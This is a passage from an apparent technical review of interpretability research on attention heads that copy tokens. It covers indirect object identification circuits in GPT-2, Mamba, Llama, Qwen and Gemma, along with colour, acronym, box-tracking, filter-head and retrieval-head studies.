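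Larger models also had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 for IOI. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to more heads sharing each role. The GPT-2 models fit this pattern, with three main movers in the small model and at least five in the medium one. Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks and one family of models, and they warn that trends may differ on harder tasks because those allow more ways to reach an answer.

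### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI in GPT-2 small and three newer models. Accuracy was 99% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 92% for GPT-2 small, 83% for Gemma-2 2B and 71% for Llama-3.1 8B. The largest model did worst, but the models had to generate the right name, and a larger model may more often continue with some other suitable word. This accuracy may therefore understate how well it chooses between the names.

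The benchmark scores each circuit-finding method by how much of the model's logit difference its circuits recover at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. A high score means that the selected components can do the task, but it doesn't show whether any of them is a name mover. Seth and colleagues found circuits automatically in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2, but their results also don't show whether those circuits contain name movers.

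Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads one at a time from three Qwen2.5 models and three Pythia models, and measured how many he had to remove to eliminate 80% of the logit difference on IOI. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share key and value matrices (grouped query attention), while each Pythia head has its own.

| Model | Layers | Logit difference | Layer of the most important head | Removals needed |
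|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.29 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.55 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.39 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped query attention concentrates the circuit in one head and so makes large models easier to study. The comparison is uneven, because removing one shared key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables the six or seven heads that use it. All six models also prefer the right name only weakly on his sentences, compared with GPT-2 small's 3.56 on the sentences it was tested on. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so a fair test would need matched models with and without shared key-value heads.

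The most important heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are unlikely to be name movers. They are in layer 0, where the residual stream at END contains only information about the word "to", so their queries cannot favour the name that occurs once. Removing the attention heads of layer 0 also cut the same models' accuracy on factual questions by more than 90%, so these heads probably do something that many tasks need.

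The head in Qwen2.5-0.5B is a better candidate. It is in the last layer, so no later head can use its output, and it must affect the prediction almost directly, as a mover does. Without it, the wrong name scores 0.15 higher than the right one. Venkatesh did not test where the head attends or whether it copies the tokens there.

In the Pythia models, the most important heads lie between half and two-thirds of the way through the network. S-inhibition heads are in this region in both GPT-2 models. They are harder to replace than movers, so removing one head at a time may identify them before movers.

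*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that there is no catalogue of Gemma circuits to compare its results against. Its survey of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B identified several induction heads without using labels. Gemma therefore has one component of the IOI circuit, but the survey did not establish that the model has name movers. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in these studies all date from 2024, and the results are not direct evidence about later or much larger models.

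### A model without attention heads

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, uses two models to illustrate research on IOI: GPT-2 small and Mamba-370m. Mamba is a recurrent network that has no attention heads and instead carries a hidden state from one token to the next. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D_t x_t$$

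Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $y_t$ is the output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The values of $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the current token affects what the layer keeps, adds and reads out. Before this step, a convolution mixes each position with the three before it. Information can move between positions only through the state or the convolution.

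Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied the 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, which has 48 layers and gets about 96% of their IOI sentences right. They focused on sentences with three names, where two people give something and the model has to name the third, because they found the two-name version too simple and its results misleading.

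They first blocked every layer from moving task information between positions by giving each layer's convolution the inputs from an altered sentence. Then they restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and both it and layer 15 were in every final set. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, although removing the whole layer damaged the model. Layer 0 seems to work mostly within each position, much like the first MLP in GPT-2 small.

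Layer 39's convolution shifts information about each name one position forward, much as previous token heads do in GPT-2 small. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why it does this. They could make the model output another name by replacing layer 39's representation of a name with that other name's average representation. The representations differ between a name's first and second mention, which might help the layer distinguish repeated names from the one that occurs only once.

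Layer 39 writes its useful output only at the final position, where it promotes the answer, so it does the job that name movers do in a transformer. But the hidden state blends information from all earlier tokens, and the layer has no attention weights to show directly which name it is reading. The tests that define a mover head compare its attention to a name with its effect on that name's logit, so this architecture would need an equivalent test.

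*Towards Universality* (2024) used path patching to study induction in Mamba, on sequences of the form A B … A, and found a similar bottleneck. Patching the hidden state just before the second A had by far the largest effect at layer 17, a smaller effect at layer 20, and little effect at most other layers.

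## Do the same heads do the copying in other tasks?

Many of the IOI heads also copy tokens in tasks that resemble IOI, but few do so in tasks that don't resemble it. GPT-2 medium reuses most of its IOI heads to name the colour of an object. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 also copies letters into acronyms. On ordinary text, 9.9 mostly copies names, but several other heads from the IOI circuit seem to do something else.

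### Naming the colour of an object

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task adapted from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt starts with a solved example, which shows the model that the answer should be a colour. It then lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The prompt ends with a question about the colour of one of them, here the pencil, followed by "A:". The researchers built 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of object and eight colours, and paired each prompt with a variant in which the question is about a different object.

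GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium. It always copied one of the three listed colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. Head 15.14 supplied 28% of the logit difference and head 16.15 supplied 13%, with smaller contributions from 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. All five are also movers in the same model's IOI circuit, though 18.5 matters much more for names and 15.14 is the strongest mover for colours.

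The heads that affect the movers' queries are different from those in IOI, where the S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In this task, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, and to a lesser extent 13.3, bring information about the question to END. They attend mostly to the object's name in the question ("pencil") and to the word "color". Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads, a term from earlier work on multiple-choice questions.

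Blocking these heads' attention from END to the words of the question reduced accuracy to 35%, which is close to chance. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%. Blocking attention to "pencil" alone also reduced accuracy to about chance, but blocking attention to "color" did not reduce it, perhaps because the solved example already shows that the answer is a colour.

The content gatherers' values at "pencil" depend on induction heads such as 9.3 and duplicate token heads such as 6.4. These heads attend from the second "pencil" to the first one or the token after it, as their counterparts in IOI do with the repeated name.

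In the list, "blue" comes before "pencil", so the movers' keys at "blue" can't record that it is the pencil's colour, just as the keys at the opening names in IOI can't depend on what follows them. The query has to pick out a place in the list instead, much as the position signal does in IOI. This fits the researchers' finding that the model's answers are sensitive to the order of the colours.

The distinction between steering a mover head away from one token and steering it towards another is also not sharp. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace one route in GPT-2 small, from attention layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9's attention scores. The signal lowered 9.9's score for the repeated name when that name came after "and", and raised its score for the other name, the right answer, when the repeated name came before "and". Eight pairs of features explained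 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts.

### Counting the overlap

Merullo and colleagues compared the two circuits in GPT-2 medium by keeping the top 2% of heads at each patching stage, which they judged to be the smallest cut-off that includes every head with a role in either task. Of the 32 heads this gave, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. The three S-inhibition heads and negative head 19.1 were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colour-task circuit.

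By this count, the IOI circuit has 29 heads, the colour circuit has 28, and they share 25. Two random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two, so chance can't explain the overlap. The shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the colour circuit, but another cut-off would give different lists and could change these percentages. Merullo and colleagues call such comparisons difficult because researchers have no well-defined rule for deciding whether a component belongs to a circuit. Other tasks may also not divide into the same three steps.

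They chose the colour task because its strategy looked similar to the one in IOI, so 78% is probably not typical. They also analysed two tasks without that similarity:

| Task in GPT-2 medium | Components in the circuit | Attention heads among them | Shared with IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object's colour | 28 | 28 | 25 |
| Completing a later year ("greater-than") | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Naming a country's capital | 16 | 7 | 4 |

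In the greater-than task, the prompt says that an event lasted from the year 1732 to the year "17", and the model has to continue with a number above 32. Induction heads attend to "32", and MLPs do most of the comparison. The three heads shared with IOI (6.15, 7.2 and 9.9) are all induction heads. Head 14.14 also attends to "32" and is a mover in the colour task. Merullo and colleagues don't count it as a fourth shared head, although they list it elsewhere among the strongest IOI movers. For GPT-2 small, they report essentially no overlap between the published greater-than and IOI circuits.

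The overlap with the IOI circuit is smaller when every component is counted than when only attention heads are, because the IOI circuit lists no MLPs. For the capitals task, 4 of 16 components are shared, or 4 of 7 if only heads are counted.

Heads 16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12 are movers. In "The capital of France is", they attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris". Early MLPs build up the information at "France" before the movers read it. So a mover copies what the residual stream holds at a position, which in IOI sentences is mainly the name itself.

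In larger models, different heads may do the copying in different tasks. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, IOI and colour, in two bigger versions of GPT-2. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 large, and none were in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers on both tasks, and one acted as a negative mover on both. This preliminary check patched heads only to the logits, so it doesn't show whether the earlier steps match.

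### Forcing heads to attend to the wrong colours

GPT-2 medium's S-inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, are active in the colour task but don't help. They attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, and don't favour the wrong colours. Patching them raised the logit difference by around 1 to 3%. Negative head 19.1 is almost inactive in this task.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model would do better if these four heads behaved as they do in IOI. They forced each head to split its attention at END equally between the two wrong colours.

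| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes. On the 496 prompts it had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The movers' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that gained most tended to be those with the largest direct effect before the intervention (rank correlation 0.69).

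The result shows that the connection from S-inhibition heads to movers also works for colours and without a repeated name. But the researchers used the right answer to set the attention, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 medium could use this connection to solve the task. With only three colours, identifying the two wrong ones also identifies the right one.

The gain from head 19.1 alone is weak evidence about the circuit, because any head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to will help if it attends to the wrong answers. Head 12.3 also lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this direct effect too small to explain the improvement. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would help show how much of the gain is specific to the S-inhibition heads.

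Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't use its S-inhibition heads here because the information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Head 12.3 can use the output of heads 11.6 and 11.7, but not that of 12.15, which is in the same layer. A larger model might have more suitable heads in later layers.

A large portion of the model's mistakes have a simpler cause. Head 19.15 attends too strongly to "brown" and copies it, sometimes even from the solved example.

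### Copying letters and argument names

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. To rule out memorised answers, they built 800 prompts from unusual combinations of nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should complete with "WVZ". Each capital letter is a separate token. On average, the correct letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the strongest wrong letter, a gap that makes the correct letter about nine times as probable.

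García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on altered prompts and found four heads that matter for all three letters of the acronym: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. To predict a letter, these heads, which they call letter mover heads, attend from the last token to the capital at the start of the corresponding word. The heads turn a capital with a space before it, as it appears in the word, into the same capital without a space, as it appears in the acronym. This mapping is clear in the four heads' combined OV matrices but faint in 8.11's matrix alone.

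The full circuit adds heads 5.8, 4.11, 2.2 and 1.0, which pass on information about the previous word. When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside this eight-head circuit with its average, the circuit did the task as well as the whole model or slightly better. Head 8.11 alone raised the third letter's logit difference from about −1 to about 2.

Five of these eight heads are also among the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Head 9.9 is a name mover, 10.10 is a backup name mover, 5.8 is a fuzzy induction head, and 2.2 and 4.11 are previous token heads. The eight don't include the other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, or any of the four S-inhibition heads.

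The letter movers have to find the word whose letter comes next. For the second and third letters, they can use the letters already written, and altering those letters hurt the prediction more than altering the earlier words did. For the first letter, nothing has been written yet, so the model has to use the words' positions.

The researchers found that head 8.11 gets information about position from earlier heads' attention to the first token of the prompt. A token further from the start divides its attention among more earlier tokens, so its weight on the first token tends to be smaller, and that weight indicates the token's position. Swapping these weights between the first and third capitals changed 8.11's attention considerably, while swapping GPT-2's position embeddings for the two capitals hardly changed it. When the researchers swapped both, the model on average predicted the third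 word's letter as the first letter.

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found similar behaviour in a much smaller model with no MLPs, described in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Their circuit predicts argument names in docstrings, which are notes inside a Python function that explain the function and its arguments. At the end of the circuit, "argument mover" heads copy the name of the next argument from earlier in the prompt. As in the acronym circuit, one head gets position information from the fact that tokens cannot attend to later tokens. Another head does different jobs in different parts of the prompt.

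The docstring model and GPT-2 small are separate models, so this evidence is about the type of head, not individual heads. It is also incomplete, because the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

### What the heads do on ordinary text

Each of these tasks shows a head only on prompts that need copying. Kissane and colleagues looked at every head in GPT-2 small on ordinary text, using the sparse autoencoders they had trained on each attention layer. Because each feature covers a layer's twelve heads together, one can split its direction into twelve parts, one for each head. The researchers scored how much head $k$ is responsible for feature $i$ by the length of its part:

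$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

As an invented example, if head 9.9's part has length 3, head 9.6's has length 1, and the other ten have length 0.1 each, head 9.9's score is 3/5, or 0.6.

For each of the model's 144 heads, they examined by hand the texts that activate the ten highest-scoring features. The table compares the results with the heads' roles in IOI.

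| Head | Role in IOI | Top features on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate token | repeated tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| 4.11 | previous token | previous token (all 10) |
| 6.9 | induction | induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
| 9.9 | name mover | copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | specific concepts, such as actions done to the eyes |
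| 10.1 | backup name mover | physical or spatial properties, such as "up" or "full" |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | repeated digits and parts of web addresses |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | official titles |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | completing capital letters |

Head 9.9 and the early heads each play a similar role on ordinary text and in IOI. The S-inhibition and backup heads in the table mostly don't, so their roles in IOI may be side effects of other jobs. Head 10.10's features match its role as a letter mover, a role that García-Carrasco and colleagues found by a different method. Head 8.1, which is not in the IOI circuit, copies prepositions such as "with" and "from".

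Kissane and colleagues confirmed the two roles of head 10.2 without the autoencoder. They built one set of texts in which a digit recurs, as in "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and another in which each text ends in a partial web address. Removing 10.2 increased the loss on both sets more than removing any other head in layer 10.

Most heads seem to have several roles. All ten features were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, and another eight heads had one or two exceptions. The researchers treat a match as weak evidence of a single role, because a head could still do something else outside its top ten features. Their method also leaves out behaviour that several heads produce together.

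The method may also underestimate copying in the late layers. Kissane and colleagues tested the autoencoders on IOI sentences by replacing each layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions changed little for layers 1 to 6 but noticeably for layers 7 to 11. They suggest that the late layers have a separate feature for each name, and that each feature is active too rarely for the autoencoder to learn it well. If so, the table could miss name copying in the backup heads.

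They did find many features in the late layers that respond to an earlier name and strongly raise its logit. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 contribute most to these features. The features appeared often enough among the first 30 random features they examined that they think name copying might explain a surprisingly large fraction of what the late attention layers do, though they don't give a figure. In layer 10, they also found features that lower the logit of an earlier token, mainly through head 10.7. These match the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues described.

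Heads in larger models can also look different outside the task where researchers first noticed them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had singled out one head because it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, none of the passages that activated this head most were multiple-choice questions.

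In the examples Luger and colleagues studied, the head always copied what was stored at the attended position. When the model was about to produce a certain kind of content, the head attended to content of that kind that the model had marked as relevant. This happened with multiple-choice answers, sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue. Their best guess is that the head has one general copying role, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and could not describe the role precisely enough to test it on others.

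## How do larger models find the item to copy?

Larger models find the item to copy with a query that they build from the question at the last position. The query can describe the item's place in a list, the word it goes with, or a property such as being a fruit. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one name, so the models copy the other. In most questions, the model instead has to find the item through something the text says about it, as in "The apple is in box F. Which box holds the apple?"

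### Tracking what is in a box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced this process in Llama-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Each object comes before its box label so that the model cannot find the answer by looking for an earlier copy of "Box F contains the". The model names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice.

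As in GPT-2 medium's colour task, the word to copy comes before the word it is paired with, so the key at "apple" can't contain information about the box. Llama-7B's query instead mainly uses the apple's position in the list.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer and found four groups of heads. They describe the circuit as pairs of a head and a token position, and the counts below are of these pairs.

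| Group | Pairs | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the list | gather information from that part of the list |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | take up the position of the box's object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | last token | bring that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | last token | attend to the object at that position and copy it |

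The first two groups pass information through the values of the next group's heads, and the third group, the position transmitters, changes the value fetchers' queries. Four heads belong to more than one group, so the 72 pairs involve 67 different heads.

To test what each group carries, the researchers patched its heads' outputs from one prompt into another that shared no objects or boxes with the first. In one test, the original prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box, while the donor prompt asks about the third box in its own list. If the patched heads carry a position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the original list. Fourteen of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried the position. In a separate test, all 40 value fetchers carried the object itself, so the model gave the donor prompt's answer. Patching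 the structure readers had no effect in any of the tests, and their name comes only from where they attend.

When Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated all other heads, the circuit still answered correctly 66% of the time. But the circuit is incomplete, because without the value fetchers the full model got 19% right and the circuit got none. Backup heads could explain the difference. Still, 19% is close to chance, while removing GPT-2 small's three name movers barely hurts its performance.

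The value fetchers fit the definition of a mover head well. They attend from the last token mainly to the right object, and patching them directly lowers that object's probability. The evidence that they copy comes from the patched answers, since the researchers did not compute a copy score from the weights. The position transmitters play a similar role to the content gatherer heads in GPT-2 medium's colour task and are not movers.

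### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on more specialised data. Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, two of which were trained on arithmetic and became better at tracking boxes. They ran the Llama-7B circuit in each version with the same heads.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Llama-7B circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
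| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit accounts for most of the improved models' performance, and patching showed that its groups still have the same roles. A new search in Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 pairs, which Prakash and colleagues call roughly a superset of the old one. They conclude that fine-tuning added components.

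That conclusion is uncertain. Only 54 of the 72 original pairs are in the new circuit. The search in Goat-7B also started from 200 candidates, compared with 90 in Llama-7B, so it was likely to find a larger circuit. When the researchers ran the Goat-7B circuit in Llama-7B, it got 77% right, better than the full Llama-7B model. Many of the additional heads may therefore have been useful before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the circuit does better than the full model because it leaves out negative heads.

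They then copied head outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B on the same prompt to find which step had improved. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but these outputs also reflect any improvement in the earlier steps, so this doesn't show that the fetching itself improved. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy well above Llama-7B's normal level, so at least some of the gain comes from better information about position.

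### Following a pointer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general pattern called a lookback. The model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where it forms part of a query that matches the address and retrieves the payload. An induction head also matches a query with an earlier key, but its query comes from a word that the text repeats.

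They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct with short stories in which two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the researchers' account, the model finds "coffee" in five steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for characters and containers hold their order of appearance. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container.
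2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds an address, "second character, second container", and a payload, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the last token receives the pointer "second character, second container". This matches the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds "second drink", which now serves as a pointer.
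5. Between layers 52 and 56, this pointer matches "coffee", and the model copies the word.

Prakash and colleagues tested the last two steps with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They replaced the last token's residual stream in the first story with the one from the second. If the vector contains the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contains the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story's question.

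Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", while patching after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. So the last token encodes a position in the story for many layers before it encodes a word.

The final retrieval resembles what a mover head does. Step 3 retrieves a position, so any head that does this is closer to an S-inhibition head or a position transmitter. The experiments patched all or a selected part of the residual stream and did not isolate the heads responsible.

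Lookbacks can also carry information about who saw what. When a sentence says that one character can watch the other, later tokens, between layers 24 and 31, use a pointer to that sentence to retrieve information. This information seems to identify the character being watched, but Prakash and colleagues could not confirm this with only two characters.

### Position, word or direct pointer

Ordering works well with two characters, but it becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of related items in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three ways to identify the wanted item:

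- A **positional** signal identifies the group by its place in the list.
- A **lexical** signal identifies the group by the word in the question, such as "pen".
- A **reflexive** signal points directly to the wanted word.

Patching can distinguish the three. In the original prompt, the bottle is in box C, the pen in A, the ball in Q and the rock in N, and the question is about the rock. In the donor prompt, the bottle is in Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and the question is about the pen. The researchers replace the original prompt's last-token vector with the donor's, just before the model retrieves the answer.

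| Signal in the donor's vector | Content | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the third group | Q |
| lexical | the group with "pen" | A |
| reflexive | the word "C" | C |
| none of these | | N |

With 20 groups, the positional signal alone determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers fell near the position it indicated, as if the signal were only approximate there.

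The other two signals then make up for this, and which one matters depends on where the wanted word is in its group. Given "Tim loves tea", the model can use the lexical signal to answer "What does Tim love?", because the key at "tea" can contain information about "Tim". It can't answer "Who loves tea?" this way, because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the key at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea". Instead, the "tea" in the statement can store a pointer to "Tim", which the model copies to the "tea" in the question and then to the last token.

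To test whether a vector held a pointer to a word or the word itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donor prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. Patching in the donor's vector just before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", so the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the original prompt. Patching one layer later did make the model output "cod", so the first result was not due to a general block on words missing from the prompt.

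They also blocked attention from the question's word to earlier parts of the prompt. On questions that rely on the reflexive signal, blocking attention to the matching word and the token after it lowered accuracy to 6%. On questions that rely more on the lexical signal, accuracy was still 90% with attention to all the listed items blocked. This fits the account, because a model can build a lexical signal from the question alone but has to get a reflexive pointer from the list.

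To see how the signals combine, the researchers fitted a formula for the logit of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals indicate. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each other term adds weight to only one group. For groups of three items, the table gives the similarity between the formula's predictions and Gemma-2-2B's, where 1 means identical.

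| Terms in the formula | Wanted item first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| no lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| no reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| no positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal weight on every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A rule that always picks the exact position does worse than equal weights, because the model often chooses a neighbouring group. The formula predicts probabilities averaged over 150 patched runs for each combination of signals, so it could be less accurate on individual prompts.

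Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal became so imprecise that it carried almost no information in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

The 2024 position test showed that Llama-7B's heads carry a position, but it could not detect whether they also carry a reflexive pointer. The donor and original prompts shared no objects or boxes, so a reflexive pointer from the donor had nothing to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on position alone when the other signals have no target.

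### Filter heads

Some questions describe the item by a property, without naming any word in the list. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find the fruit in a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen". They found middle-layer heads whose queries at the last token encode the property being asked about.

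To show this, the researchers took a head's query from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted it into a prompt asking for a vehicle in a different list. Head 35.19 then attended to the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle. Patching one head this way was usually not enough to change the answer, so they trained a mask to select heads that work together. Patching the queries of the 79 selected heads, less than 2% of the model's heads, made the model rank the fruit above every other item in 86% of cases.

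The same heads selected people by profession in 84% of cases, but by nationality in only 50%, and found rhyming words in only 4%. Prompting the model to recall the people's nationalities before the list appeared raised the nationality figure to 63%. This suggests that the heads work best when the items' vectors already contain the relevant facts.

The query seems to encode the general property rather than a particular fruit, because Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the patch still worked in 80% of cases when the source prompts asked for a fruit but listed none. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" gave a query that selected either kind of item in 65% of cases. When they patched the query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, so the keys hold the properties that the query matches.

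The selected heads are necessary for choosing an item but not for every task with lists. On item-choice questions that the model normally answers correctly, preventing the 79 heads from reading the list lowered accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to 79 random heads lowered it only to 99.6%. For counting items, blocking the heads that the mask selected for that task lowered accuracy only to 90%.

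How the model finds the item depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. If the question comes first, the model can check each item while reading the list and mark the ones that match. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed any such mark by replacing the items' vectors with vectors for the same words in neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. When they planted the mark on a wrong item, the model tended to choose that item. The attention head can therefore rely largely on the key to find the item when the question comes first, but it has to rely on the query when the question comes last.

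Filter heads share a mover's attention pattern, but the evidence does not show that they copy. The researchers selected them by their total effect on the answer, which includes effects through later layers, and did not test what their OV matrices write. Many of the same heads also work when the answer is an option's letter instead of the item. In that case they find the item but do not copy the answer, so later components must be able to turn their selection into the letter.

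### Retrieval heads in long documents

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for copying heads in models that read long texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in an unrelated document and asks the model to retrieve it. In their example, the hidden sentence describes eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

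While the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if the earlier token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same as the token being written. The retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set for which head $h$ earned credit. A head that does this for 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and labelled any head above 0.1 a retrieval head.

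Only 3 to 6% of heads in each model passed this threshold. Some were active in every test, including 12 in a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long documents, while others responded only to certain parts of the sentence. Fine-tuned models and models with extended context had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models, and their head scores had correlations above 0.8 with those of the base models. Retrieval heads therefore seem to form during the original training, even when it uses shorter texts.

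Masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. With a few heads masked, the model often left out part of the answer, such as the park. With more masked, it made up a fluent but wrong answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

Wu and colleagues also tested retrieval heads outside the needle test. Masking them lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, masking had little effect when the model answered immediately, but it hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, probably because each step has to refer back to the question.

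The retrieval score covers only part of the definition of a mover head. It measures whether a head attends to the token the model writes next, but not whether the head raises that token's logit, so a copy-suppression head like 10.7 in GPT-2 small could also score highly. Masking shows that retrieval heads as a group help the model retrieve text, but some of them could still work against it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a follow-up on optimising retrieval heads, uses the same attention-based criterion. Measuring each head's contribution to the logit of the written token would separate the heads that copy from those that suppress.

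## How does a model turn a known answer into the right letter?

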